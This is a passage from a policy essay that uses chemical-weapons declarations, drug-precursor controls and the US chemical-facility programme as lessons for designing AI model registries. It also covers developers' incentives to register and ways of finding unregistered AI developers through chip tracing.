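| Category | Examples | States declare a site above | OPCW can routinely inspect above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, VX, sulfur mustard | Any production, except laboratories making under 100 grams a year for research or medicine | Every declared facility |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | 1 kilogram to 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical | 10 kilograms to 10 tonnes |
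| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | 30 tonnes a year | 200 tonnes |
| Other organic chemicals | Many solvents and plastics ingredients | 200 tonnes a year, or 30 tonnes if they contain phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

For Schedule 2 chemicals, the inspection threshold is ten times the declaration threshold, so the OPCW knows about many sites before they grow large enough to inspect. A plant that reports 9 tonnes every year when inspections start at 10 will stand out. New York's AI law has no similar declaration-only range below its compute threshold.

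Chlorine isn't on any schedule because water companies and manufacturers use so much of it. Using it as a weapon still breaks the treaty, but nobody has to declare an ordinary tank of it. The OPCW's *Accession of the Syrian Arab Republic to the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2023) lists 20 cases in which its fact-finding mission confirmed the use of chemical weapons in Syria, 14 of them involving chlorine. The schedules rank chemicals by how well they suit a weapons programme, which is a poor guide to what an army will use when chlorine is easier to get.

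### Filing on time

Companies report to a national authority, which compiles the figures and sends them to The Hague. Britain's authority is part of its energy department, whose *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* covers declarations, inspections and licensing. An office that also handles licences already has the names of some companies that should be filing declarations.

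States must declare the previous year's activities by 31 March. The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) lists 76 states that met the deadline for 2024, including seven with nothing to declare. A year later, 101 states had filed for 2024, about a quarter of them late. Kuwait filed on 30 March 2026, almost a year after the deadline. For 2025, 72 states filed on time.

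That leaves 92 member states that had filed no declaration for 2024. Many probably have little or no chemical industry, but some may have plants that their governments never identified. The 11 states that declared they had nothing to report removed this uncertainty for their own territory, as firearms licence holders in New Zealand do when they declare that they have no guns.

States were more punctual with their plans for the most dangerous chemicals. They must declare planned work at Schedule 1 facilities at least 90 days before the year begins, and 21 of the 24 states that filed for 2026 met the deadline. For Schedule 2 and 3 plants, the deadline is 60 days before, and 35 of the 37 states with activities to declare met it. One likely reason is that these states have established chemical industries and experienced national authorities. These rates cover only states that eventually filed,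 so a state that hid a Schedule 1 facility would not lower them.

### Routine inspections and challenge inspections

States declare roughly 5,000 industrial sites. The OPCW had carried out 4,891 industry inspections in more than 80 countries by the end of August 2025, but it has visited some sites many times and others never. It planned 200 inspections in each of 2024 and 2025, down from 241 per year before the pandemic. At 200 a year, an average site would wait 25 years for a visit. The OPCW visits the most dangerous sites far more often, so an ordinary organic chemical plant would wait even longer.

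Inspectors on a routine visit compare the site with its declaration. They may look at production records, the layout of equipment and, in some cases, chemical samples. Even if visits are rare, the company has to prepare for one, which gives it a reason to file accurately. But routine inspections go only to declared sites, so a company that never declares its factory avoids them.

The treaty deals with undeclared sites through challenge inspections. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and the accused state can't refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its 41 members, or 31 governments, vote against it within 12 hours.

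No state has ever requested a challenge inspection. A government that did so might have to reveal how it knew about the site, and the accused state could retaliate by requesting an inspection in return. The inspected state can also delay access to the site for up to 108 hours after the team enters the country, long enough to move some equipment. If inspectors then found nothing, the suspect could cite the result as proof of innocence. The possibility of an inspection may have made some would-be violators less willing to build a secret plant, but there is no way to count how many plants it prevented.

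An AI regulator could avoid part of this difficulty by deciding for itself when to inspect. Under the Convention, a rival government has to make the accusation and face the diplomatic consequences.

### Syria's false declaration

Syria joined the treaty in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed more than 1,000 people by American estimates. L'Orient Today's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapon materials* (2026) reports that Russia and the United States had pressed Syria to join, and that joining averted air strikes by the United States and its allies. President Bashar al-Assad's government therefore had a stronger reason to submit a declaration than to make it complete.

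Syria filed its initial declaration on 23 October 2013, with help from OPCW staff, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Several countries provided ships and ports for removing them. The last shipment left Syria on 22 June 2014, and by January 2016 the OPCW had verified that all the declared chemicals were gone. In July 2018 the OPCW confirmed the destruction of the last of 27 declared production facilities.

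Other governments had doubts about the declaration by early 2014. That April the OPCW created a Declaration Assessment Team to examine it. Syria told the team that many of the original documents didn't exist or were unobtainable, so the team had to reconstruct the programme from other evidence. It has made 25 visits to the country, held more than 150 technical meetings, conducted more than 70 interviews with people involved in the programme and collected more than 160 samples, according to the OPCW's *Declaration Assessment Team*.

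Under this questioning Syria amended its declaration 17 times. It admitted to another production facility, four research and development facilities, work on five more chemical warfare agents and several thousand more munitions. Its records also showed it had made more of some chemicals than it had declared. According to the website Al-Bab (2020), the government once explained the difference by saying its researchers had used up 70 tonnes of sulfur mustard and 15 tonnes of nerve agent. Inspectors found these quantities hard to believe.

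The talks stalled in April 2021, when Syria refused a visa to the team's lead technical expert. By September 2023 the team had raised 24 issues and resolved four. The OPCW still couldn't verify what had happened to several hundred tonnes of chemical agents and their ingredients, or to several thousand large munitions. Syria had declared 81% of its chemicals by weight if 300 tonnes were missing from the declaration, and 59% if 900 tonnes were missing. It may have used or destroyed some of the missing material before 2013, so these percentages don't show how much it kept.

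The clearest evidence that Syria's declaration was false came from chemical attacks. A joint investigation by the OPCW and the United Nations found Syrian forces responsible for three chlorine attacks and for the release of sarin in April 2017, well after Syria had supposedly given up all its sarin. It blamed the Islamic State group for two mustard attacks. The OPCW's own investigators later found reasonable grounds to blame Syrian forces for five more attacks. Member states concluded that Syria had failed to declare and destroy all its weapons, and in 2021 suspended its voting rights. Even then, inspectors didn't know where the remaining weapons were.

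After Assad's government fell in December 2024, Syria's new authorities let OPCW teams back in from March 2025 and gave them documents that the old government had said it didn't have. By June 2026 Syria had facilitated 32 visits and handed over more than 60,000 pages, according to Flatoff (2026), in *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*.

The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that Syria had declared 26 locations, but that by May 2026 the OPCW had information about more than 100 others that might have been involved in the programme. Inspectors had visited more than 20 locations, some of them already declared, and judged that at least four could be declarable. The original list covered 87% of the locations if those four are the only additions, and 21% if all 100 are confirmed. The number of issues raised about the declaration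 had grown to 26, of which seven were resolved.

In August 2025, inspectors sampled deteriorating buried barrels. Laboratories found a chemical warfare agent in the samples and another in later samples from the same barrels. In January 2026, the inspectors visited sites near Aleppo, where 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared from a location Syria had reported to them. The Syrian army opened an investigation. In March, the teams had to leave Syria for several weeks because of the war in the region.

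They made their largest find in May, when they discovered dozens of aerial bombs and rockets and thousands of pages of records at undeclared sites in northern coastal and central Syria. UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reported that some of the rockets were of the type used in Ghouta. *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026) reported that Syria then added 42 of the bombs to its declaration and destroyed them, and that the OPCW verified their destruction in August. This was the first verified destruction of declared chemical weapons from Syria's programme inside the country since 2014. In early November a team identified what appeared to be equipment for making or using chemical weapons.

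The declaration may never be complete. Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, told Flatoff he didn't believe it could ever be 100% accurate. Israel bombed weapons sites after Assad's fall, which may have destroyed evidence along with the weapons. France warned the Security Council that inspectors were only beginning to learn how much Assad's government had hidden.

Syria's declaration was false but still useful. It led to the removal of 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and gave inspectors specific statements to test against production records, samples and interviews. Without it, they would have had suspicions but no inconsistencies to pursue. But Assad's government could withhold papers, refuse visas and sit in on every interview. Inspectors reached the undeclared bombs only after a government with an interest in disclosure took power, more than eleven years after the first filing.

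An AI regulator would usually have more power over a company than the OPCW had over Syria. It could ask a court for a search warrant or question a former employee without company representatives present. It would have much less power over a laboratory run by its own country's armed forces or by a foreign government.

### The four states outside the treaty

As of September 2025, four states had not joined the Convention. Israel has signed but not ratified it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not signed. None of the four has to declare anything to the OPCW. Members may not trade Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 chemicals with them, so staying out has a commercial cost, but that cost is small for a country with little chemical industry or one already under sanctions.

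The Chemical Weapons Convention covers 193 of 197 states, or 98%. South Sudan's absence probably matters little, but North Korea is also outside the treaty, and South Korea's defence ministry has long estimated that it has between 2,500 and 5,000 tonnes of chemical weapons. By 2023, members had destroyed all 72,304 tonnes they had declared. Any stockpile that exists today is therefore either undeclared or in a country outside the treaty, apart from munitions abandoned in past wars and new discoveries such as those in Syria. The registry covers almost none of the remaining stockpiles, which is partly a sign of success, because governments destroyed the weapons they declared.

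### Registering the sellers of drug precursors

Drug traffickers also need chemicals, most of which have ordinary uses. Acetic anhydride, for example, is used to make aspirin and plastics as well as heroin. Governments don't expect heroin laboratories to register, so they register the companies that make and sell the ingredients and require them to watch their customers.

In the United States, a company that makes, distributes, imports or exports the most closely controlled precursors, called List I chemicals, must register every year with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). The DEA can refuse or revoke a registration, so registration works partly as a licence. Handlers of List II chemicals, which include common solvents, don't have to register but must keep records of larger transactions.

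A seller must check the buyer's identity and keep a record of the sale. It must also tell the DEA about any unusually large order, odd method of payment or delivery, or unexplained loss of stock. Companies must normally notify the DEA 15 days before an import or export, which gives officials time to stop a shipment. Established customers and importers can qualify for faster treatment.

The EU requires companies to hold a licence for the most sensitive category of drug precursors, such as ephedrine, and a registration for the next category. Since 2013, companies that use large amounts of acetic anhydride have had to register, not just those that sell it. The rule was extended because traffickers had been buying the chemical inside the EU, where checks on customers were weaker. Buyers must sign a declaration stating what they will use the chemical for. Sellers must report suspicious orders,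 including those they turn down.

Before a controlled shipment leaves the EU, the exporting country notifies the country of destination, which has 15 working days to object. Many governments send these notices through an online system run by the International Narcotics Control Board, a United Nations body. An official in the importing country can then check whether the buyer exists and has a use for the amount ordered, such as 20 tonnes of acetic anhydride. The EU can let the shipment go ahead if no reply comes, so the check depends on that official having time to answer.

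These rules give officials information about people who will never register. A trafficker can create a front company, but the company still needs a convincing reason to buy, and every supplier it approaches may report it. But each supplier sees only its own sales. The United States limits a person's retail purchases of pseudoephedrine, a cold medicine that can be turned into methamphetamine, to 9 grams in 30 days. Traffickers responded by sending groups of people to many pharmacies, each buying less than the limit. Many states then connected pharmacies to a shared electronic system that blocks a sale when the buyer has already reached the limit elsewhere.

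Congress also used suppliers to get small retailers onto a list. Since 2006, shops selling these medicines have had to certify to the DEA each year that they have trained their staff and follow the rules. Many didn't, so in 2010 Congress passed a law barring distributors from supplying shops that weren't on the DEA's list. A shop that had ignored government letters now risked running out of stock, and a distributor, which might supply hundreds of shops, could check them all against one list.

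### Substitutes for listed chemicals

Traffickers can also switch to chemicals that governments haven't listed. In 1980, the United States tightened control of P2P, a main methamphetamine ingredient, and producers moved to ephedrine. When ephedrine became harder to get, they used pseudoephedrine. Mexico banned most pseudoephedrine in 2008, and the large Mexican producers went back to P2P, which they made themselves from other chemicals.

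Makers of synthetic drugs later began ordering "designer precursors", chemicals with almost no legitimate use that differ slightly from the listed ones and can be converted into them. Once governments list one, it becomes less useful and suppliers offer another. In 2017 the United Nations' drug commission put two fentanyl precursors, NPP and ANPP, under international control. It added three more in 2022 and two in 2024, as traffickers changed their methods.

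Suppose officials need two years to identify and list a new substitute, and traffickers need six months to adopt the next one. The ingredient in use will be unlisted most of the time, even if every registered company obeys the law. The registry could cover every listed chemical while most of the relevant trade takes place outside it. Listing still raises traffickers' costs, since they have to find new suppliers and recipes, and some controls have been followed by temporary falls in drug purity.

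Governments have tried to shorten the delay by listing whole families of related chemicals at once. In 2024 the commission did this for close relatives of amphetamine and ecstasy precursors. The DEA, the EU and the United Nations board also keep watch lists of unlisted chemicals, which companies monitor without the full burden of registration. EU countries can stop a shipment of an unlisted chemical if they have enough evidence that a drug laboratory will use it.

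The AI equivalent of a substitute chemical is a method that gets the same capability from less compute. The European Commission can respond by designating a model below its compute threshold. But the record of drug controls suggests that this power works best when suppliers are already watching for new methods, because officials otherwise learn of substitutes mainly from seizures.

### The fertilizer dealer in West, Texas

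After the attacks of September 2001, American officials worried that terrorists might steal dangerous chemicals or blow up a plant near a city. Congress authorised the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards in 2006. The Department of Homeland Security listed about 300 "chemicals of interest" and set a threshold quantity for each. Any facility that held more than the threshold had 60 days to submit an online questionnaire called a Top-Screen.

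The department used the answers to decide which facilities were high-risk, and only those had to prepare security plans and accept inspections. More than 40,000 facilities filed during the programme, but only about 3,200 were classed as high-risk when it ended. Some facilities, including public water systems and many ports, never had to file because other laws covered them or Congress had exempted them.

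On 17 April 2013, a fire at the West Fertilizer Company in the town of West, Texas, set off its stock of ammonium nitrate. The explosion killed 15 people, most of them emergency responders, and injured more than 260. The company had never filed a Top-Screen. The filing threshold for its type of ammonium nitrate was 2,000 pounds, or one US ton, and the company had told a Texas state agency that it held up to 270 tons.

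The state filing suggests that the company didn't know about the federal requirement, since a business trying to hide its ammonium nitrate would be unlikely to report it to Texas. The company was also on file with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) because it stored anhydrous ammonia, another dangerous chemical. So at least two agencies knew about the facility, but the department responsible for anti-terrorism rules did not.

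A Top-Screen might not have prevented the explosion. The programme dealt mainly with theft and attack, not with hazards such as wooden storage bins or a town built close to a fertilizer store. Federal investigators concluded in 2016 that someone had started the fire deliberately, but others disputed this. Security measures might have kept an arsonist out, but the department would first have had to class the site as high-risk.

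### Comparing the registry with other agencies' lists

In August 2013 President Obama ordered federal agencies to share information on chemical facilities. The department began comparing its Top-Screens with the EPA's list of roughly 12,500 facilities that had filed accident-prevention plans, and with records from some states. It found thousands of possible non-filers and wrote to them, and hundreds then submitted Top-Screens.

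Many of the others had done nothing wrong. The EPA and the department used different chemical lists and thresholds, and the EPA's list included water treatment plants that didn't have to file with the department. One agency might also record a place under the parent company's name and a postal address, while another recorded the same place under the plant's name and a map reference. Without a shared identification number, officials had to check many apparent gaps by hand.

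In 2014 GAO, Congress's auditor, found that more than 1,300 facilities had reported to the department that they held ammonium nitrate, but that state records showed there were more. Some of these may have been exempt, so GAO couldn't say exactly how many had broken the rule.

Comparing two lists can also help estimate how many facilities are on neither. Suppose a registry has 1,300 entries and a state inspector independently finds 100 facilities that should be on it. If 65 of them are, the registry covers about 65% of facilities, and the true total is about 1,300 ÷ 0.65, or 2,000. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. The method assumes that appearing on one list doesn't make a facility more likely to appear on the other. In practice, large companies with compliance staff tend to appear on both and small businesses on neither, so the estimate is usually too low.

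In December 2014, Congress passed a law requiring the department to work with other agencies, business associations and labour organisations to identify facilities that should have filed but had not. The trade associations could reach small dealers who read their industry's newsletter but never read federal announcements.

### Inaccurate reports and the programme's end

A filed Top-Screen could still be wrong. Facilities with chemicals that might form a toxic cloud had to use an EPA calculator to work out how far the cloud could travel, then enter the distance. The department used this distance to estimate how many people were in danger. In 2015 GAO recalculated the distance for a sample of facilities and estimated that more than 2,700 of about 6,400 such facilities, or 44%, had reported it wrongly.

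These mistakes probably came more often from confusion than deceit. But a facility that understated the distance would appear less dangerous, and might avoid being classed as high-risk and therefore avoid inspection. In response to GAO, the department identified 158 facilities that could do the greatest harm if their figures were wrong, and asked them to file again. This was a sensible use of limited staff, since correcting all 2,700 reports would have taken far longer and most of the errors would not have changed how the department treated the facility.

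GAO also found that 34 of the 69 high-risk facilities in its sample had missed the agreed date for at least one planned security measure. When GAO reported, the department had carried out compliance inspections at only 83 of the 1,727 facilities whose security plans it had approved. A registry entry describing a security measure was therefore poor evidence that the measure was in place until an inspector had checked.

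The programme ended on 28 July 2023 because Congress let its legal authority expire. The House of Representatives had voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but Senator Rand Paul objected to passing the extension without a full debate, and the Senate didn't act in time. The department could no longer require Top-Screens or carry out mandatory inspections, and it stopped checking facility workers' names against the federal terrorist watch list. It had been carrying out about 160 inspections a month, and more than a third of past inspections had found at least one security gap.

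The department kept its old records, but they began to go out of date at once because plants open, close and change what they store. If a tenth of facilities change in an important way each year and nobody reports it, only about 73% of the entries would be accurate after three years. Canada voted to destroy its long-gun records, whereas the American chemical registry began to go out of date because one senator objected to a routine extension. A registry that Congress must renew every few years can end even when almost all legislators support it.

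### Why large sites are easier to register

Coverage is usually easier with few sites, because officials can follow up each missing return individually. Only 24 states declared planned Schedule 1 production for 2026, so an OPCW official could telephone all their national authorities in a day or two. The American department had to deal with tens of thousands of facilities, many of which it didn't know existed. Inspectors can also visit each site more often when there are fewer of them. Two hundred visits a year would be enough to inspect 50 sites four times each, but only 4% of 5,000 sites once.

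Large sites leave more records. A big plant may appear in tax, electricity, employment and environmental records, all kept by people with no interest in hiding it. If each of the four has an independent 50% chance of revealing an unregistered site, the chance of discovery is 94%. For a small workshop that appears in only two kinds of record, with a 20% chance in each, it is 36%. The records are never fully independent, so the real difference may be smaller. West Fertilizer was in two sets of records and still went unnoticed until officials compared them.

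Suppliers can push even small sites to register if those sites depend on them. A pharmacy is much smaller than a chemical plant, but it has to keep buying medicine, and a distributor that may lawfully supply only certified shops will ask for its certification. The pharmacy then has to register to stay in business. Suppliers have much less influence over a one-off buyer, who can disappear after the sale. Developers of large models fall somewhere in between. One that owns its chips may not need a seller again for several years, while one that rents them needs its cloud company every day.

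Trade records can reveal deals that suppliers don't report. Between 2014 and 2016, Belgian companies sent Syria many tonnes of isopropanol, a common solvent that can also be used to make sarin, without the export licences that EU law required. They still declared the goods to customs, and researchers from Syrian Archive, working with Belgian journalists, found the trade in public United Nations statistics. A court in Antwerp convicted three companies in 2019.

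All these advantages weaken when a government runs the unregistered site. Assad's government controlled the factories, the customs posts and the people who might have given evidence, so the programme's size did little to expose it. An outside inspector would have needed records from foreign suppliers, which were scattered across many countries, some of them decades old.

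## Why a developer would register or hold out

A regulator can fine a private developer, and its customers and suppliers can refuse to deal with it. Neither threat meant much to Assad's government. Whether they are enough to make an AI company register depends on what registration costs it. In simple terms, a developer registers when:

C < p × F + V

C is the yearly cost of registering, including staff time, fees and any harm from disclosing information. p is the chance that the regulator detects an unregistered developer and penalizes it, and F is the penalty. V is the yearly value of anything only registered developers can have, such as the right to sell to the government. Few managers would do this calculation. Large companies usually file routine paperwork because their lawyers tell them to. But the calculation helps show which parts of a law give developers a reason to register.

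### Fines and the chance of detection

New York's penalty of $1,000 a day comes to $365,000 a year. Suppose a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold would spend $100,000 a year on its filing and $200,000 on its share of the state office's costs, or $300,000 in total. Under the New York State Senate's text, a developer caught without a filing owes its unpaid share as well as the penalty, so this company would owe $565,000 for a year without one. If registration brought no other advantage, holding out would be cheaper on average whenever the chance of detection was below 53%. If the attorney general also won the maximum $1 million for a first violation, the break-even chance would fall to 19%.

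The EU's maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog. For a company with a turnover of €500 million, both amounts are €15 million. If registering cost that company €300,000, it could expect to save money by holding out only if the chance of detection was below 2%.

| Chance of detection | New York's daily penalty over a year, any covered company | EU maximum, €500 million turnover | EU maximum, €40 billion turnover |
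|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $3,650 | €150,000 | €12 million |
| 10% | $36,500 | €1.5 million | €120 million |
| 50% | $182,500 | €7.5 million | €600 million |
| 90% | $328,500 | €13.5 million | €1.08 billion |

The table multiplies each penalty by the chance of detection. It probably overstates the expected penalty in the EU, because the Commission prefers to begin with talks and may never impose the maximum. A developer that notifies the Commission of its model as soon as officials ask might pay nothing.

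Waiting for a letter could also work in New York. The office can impose the daily penalty only after notice and a hearing, and the text doesn't specify whether it can count the days before the notice. If it can't, a developer could ignore the law until the office writes, file the next day and owe almost nothing beyond its share of the costs. The EU partly addresses this tactic. Once the AI Office has sent a formal request for information, a company can be fined just for ignoring it or answering inaccurately.

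The chance of detection varies far more between developers than the fines do. It is close to 100% for a company that advertises its models, because an official only has to read the announcement. It may be a few percent for a laboratory that keeps its model in-house, unless an employee reports it. Mätzler notes that the AI Office has opened a whistleblower tool, a complaint tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other developers' models. If these raised the chance of detection from 2% to 10%, they would deter as much as a fivefold increase in the fine.

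New York's penalty is $1,000 a day both for failing to file and for leaving false information uncorrected. A dishonest developer may therefore prefer filing false information to not filing, because its name will appear on the published list and officials will have less reason to look for it.

### Customers who must refuse

Losing customers would cost most developers much more than New York's fine. If a company with $500 million in revenue lost a tenth of its sales because it was unregistered, it would lose $50 million, about 137 times the total of a year of daily fines. This is why the two main proposals for a model registry rely on banning the use of unregistered models. Hadfield and colleagues would apply the ban to companies, individuals and government agencies, so that any customer could ask a developer for evidence of registration.

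McKernon and colleagues point to similar rules elsewhere. Banks must verify their customers' identities, pharmacies must check that a prescription for a controlled drug comes from a licensed practitioner, and American employers face penalties for knowingly hiring people who aren't allowed to work. In each case the government gets thousands of businesses to make checks that its own staff could never make. McKernon and colleagues contrast this with tax enforcement, which is limited by the number of auditors.

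Under the plan, anyone could look up whether a model was registered, while the rest of its entry stayed confidential. Registered developers would receive a digital certificate and a logo to display. Customers would have six to twelve months to learn the rule before it applied to them. Fines would be higher for larger businesses and heavier use.

McKernon and colleagues expect the rule to work best between businesses, since prosecuting every member of the public who used an unregistered chatbot would waste public money. A phone maker that faced a large fine would want its AI supplier to guarantee in the contract that the model was registered or fell below the threshold. Customers usually can't verify a claim about training compute, so a developer could lie and still sell, but it would risk lawsuits from customers as well as a fine from the state.

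### Cloud companies, insurers, investors and public buyers

A customer ban has little effect until a developer has something to sell. Cloud companies can act earlier, because many developers rent the chips they train on. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) cites several proposals for oversight through these companies, including one for "know-your-customer" checks like those banks make. A cloud company could ask for a registration number before renting out enough computing power to cross the threshold. Lawmakers would have to require this of all the large cloud companies, or developers would move to one that didn't ask.

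The check also requires a registry that developers must join before training. New York's law would meet this requirement because it forbids a large developer to develop a frontier model there without a current filing. Under McKernon and colleagues' registry, developers could wait to register until just before release, so a cloud company would find no entry to check during training.

Insurers and investors might require developers to register, even though no law obliges them to. Ship insurers commonly refuse to cover a vessel that no recognised inspection body has classed, because they would have to pay for the losses. An AI insurer could likewise exclude claims involving unregistered models, and an investor could make registration a condition of funding. They would probably do so only if failing to register could seriously damage the company. A fine of 3% of turnover, or an order to withdraw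 a model from the European market, could do that. A penalty of $365,000 a year would hardly affect the value of a company worth billions, so insurers and investors are more likely to require registration where the legal penalties are already severe.

Governments can also make registration a condition of their own contracts, without requiring private customers to do the same. This could give a developer that sells to ministries and armed forces a strong incentive to register, but it gives none to a developer that sells only to consumers.

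### Developers beyond this pressure

Some developers have no customers to lose. A start-up still training its first model has no sales, but it does have investors and probably rents computing power from a cloud company. Lawmakers who want to influence the start-up have to act through them. A non-profit laboratory with donated funds and its own chips may need neither investors nor a cloud company.

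A company with plenty of customers can also leave its best model unregistered without risking their business, if it uses that model only in-house. For example, a search company might train a frontier model to speed up its own research and sell none of the model's output. A ban on using unregistered models would technically cover the company itself, but no outside buyer would ask for a registration number. A fine based on the whole company's turnover would still be a strong threat if the law covered in-house models and officials had a reasonable chance of finding the model.

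Government projects may be exempt, as public bodies are in New York. Even if a law covered them, a fine would move money from one part of the government to another, and a defence ministry wouldn't cut off its own laboratory. Sanctions and restrictions on chip sales may have some effect on a foreign government's laboratory, but a domestic registry has almost none.

Anonymous publishers of model weights have the least reason to register. Officials can't fine a publisher they haven't identified, and a fine set as a percentage of turnover is zero for a publisher with no revenue. Both p × F and V are close to zero, so even a ten-minute form takes more effort than it is worth to the publisher. Registering would also end the publisher's anonymity.

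A customer ban could still lead someone to register those weights. A bank or software company couldn't lawfully build on the model until somebody registered it, so a hosting company that wanted to sell access might register it. The registry would then list the hosting company, though perhaps not the person who trained the model. China already requires a company that runs an open-source model for the public to file if nobody else has.

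### Secrets, later duties and fees

A short registration form takes little effort to fill in, but developers may worry more about who reads it. McKernon and colleagues warn that a detailed registry could hold the locations of data centres, the names of people with access to a model, the design of its algorithms and the results of tests for dangerous abilities. Competitors could copy the designs, and criminals or foreign spies could use the rest to choose a target. McKernon and colleagues therefore propose keeping nearly all of this information confidential and secure.

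Confidentiality rules don't protect a registry from hackers. In January 2024, intruders broke into the online system that held American chemical plants' Top-Screens and security plans. The agency that ran it found no evidence that the intruders had copied the files, but warned companies that they might have had access to them. If an AI registry were less secure than its largest registrants, thieves could steal the information those developers had filed more easily from the registry than from the developers themselves. New York avoids most of this danger by collecting only names, addresses, owners and contacts, though ownership can still be sensitive for a private company whose investors prefer not to be known.

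Developers may also fear what comes after registration, much as gun owners fear confiscation. McKernon and colleagues write that their registry is not a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, but the same passage lists measures it could later support, including licences, compulsory outside evaluations, audits and mandatory off-switches. They would add these only if evidence showed a need, but a company lawyer would reasonably expect some of them to follow. A developer that saw a 20% chance of registration leading to duties costing $5 million a year would add $1 million a year to its estimate of C, nearly three times New York's daily penalty.

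That calculation is right only for a developer that can stay hidden. New duties would normally apply to every developer above a threshold, registered or not, so a well-known company can't escape them by not registering. Fear of later duties is therefore more likely to lead well-known companies to lobby against the registry before it becomes law, and little-known ones to stay unregistered.

Fees can make the problem worse if a few companies pay for the whole registry, as they will in New York. If the registry cost $10 million a year and ten companies paid equally, each would owe $1 million. If two of the ten stayed undetected, the other eight would owe $1.25 million each. Those eight would have a reason to report the missing two, but a company near the revenue threshold would also have more reason to avoid registering. Funding the registry from general taxation would remove both incentives.

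### Meta and the EU's voluntary code

In July 2025, Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary set of measures that helps developers show they comply with the AI Act. Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, complained of legal uncertainties and of "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won't Sign EU's AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025). Meta refused even though companies could opt out of particular chapters, as MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025) reported. About 26 companies were among the first to sign, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI (Kroet, 2025).

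Nobody could fine Meta for declining to sign, so the expected fine, p × F, was zero and the benefits of signing were the only reason to do so. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that they could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Meta apparently thought these benefits were worth less than the code's burdens, though it may also have hoped that a public refusal would help weaken the rules.

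Meta refused only to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It must still comply with the AI Act by other means, and if it trains a model above the EU's compute threshold for the European market, it must notify the Commission like any other developer, even if it publishes the weights. Its refusal is good evidence that a voluntary registry could miss one of the largest developers, but weak evidence that Meta would ignore a compulsory one.

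In September 2026, the Commission listed 21 full signatories, plus xAI, which had accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Meta was still missing, as were all the leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. Meta's absence matters more now than in 2025. In October it released Muse Wonder, which it says matches ChatGPT and Claude at coding and professional work, and it has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to infrastructure (Constantin, 2026, *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*).

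Meta has joined other voluntary schemes. The European Commission (2026) lists it among the signatories of the separate code on marking AI-generated content. In late September, Meta, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House commitment on independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). In November, Meta agreed with Britain's data protection regulator on a monitoring and reporting scheme for its Muse product (ICO, *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse*, 2026). But in June the White House was still pressing Meta to submit its models for a voluntary government review that OpenAI, Google and others had already joined (Hale, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*, 2026).

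One explanation is that Meta joins when the burden is light. The White House commitment has no legal force, as Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) noted. Meta and xAI both joined it, though they were the two large American developers that had rejected all or part of the EU's code. Politics is an equally good explanation. The Trump administration had criticized the EU's code, and an American company has more to gain from pleasing its own president than the EU. Meta's choices alone don't show which explanation is right.

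### Short forms and long forms

The case for a light registry is that more developers will join it and officials can keep it accurate. McKernon and colleagues warn that frequent or detailed reporting could slow development and, in extreme cases, deter companies from complying. They would have the registry collect only information that serves a stated purpose, and they note that a start-up has fewer people to prepare a filing than a large laboratory does.

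A short form, however, reveals little. Officials can't tell from a name and a telephone number whether a model can help someone make a weapon, or how well its developer guards the weights. Schuett and colleagues observe that specific rules are easier to enforce but can encourage box-ticking. Even if every developer registered this way, officials could still have to rely on whatever companies chose to publish.

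Suppose 20 developers should register. If the form were one page, 19 might file it, but if it were 50 pages about models, tests and security, only 14 might. Officials would learn much more about those 14 from the longer form, but they would have no contact details for five developers who would have filed the shorter one. The longer form is probably worth it if those five are small companies with weak models, but probably not if one of them has a model that is unusually good at hacking.

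The trade-off is much weaker for well-known developers under a compulsory law. OpenAI and Google can't avoid notice by failing to register, so officials can ask them for much more information than New York does and still expect them to register. A demanding form is more likely to deter companies just above a threshold and those that modify other developers' models, since officials may not know they exist.

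Regulators can also separate registration from detailed reporting. Every developer above the threshold would file a one-page form, and officials would send longer questions to those whose models worried them. The American chemical programme worked roughly this way, as did the EU's AI Office with its first requests for information. Developers will expect the longer questions, so a short form won't reassure all of them. But a company that stays unregistered to avoid them would also lose its lawful customers if those customers have to check the registry.

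## How unregistered AI developers could be found

Chinese regulators search app stores and websites for unregistered AI services, but these searches can't find a model that its developer uses only in-house. That developer still has to buy or rent chips, house them, pay for electricity and employ people who know what the equipment is for. Officials could learn of the project from any of these steps, sometimes years before the model exists.

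### Chip sales and smuggling

Few companies make advanced AI chips, so sales records are a good place to start. The manufacturer knows its direct customers, server makers and distributors know theirs, and customs offices record shipments across borders. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them. Epoch attributes another 1.1 million to China. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further research could trace many of these, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for.

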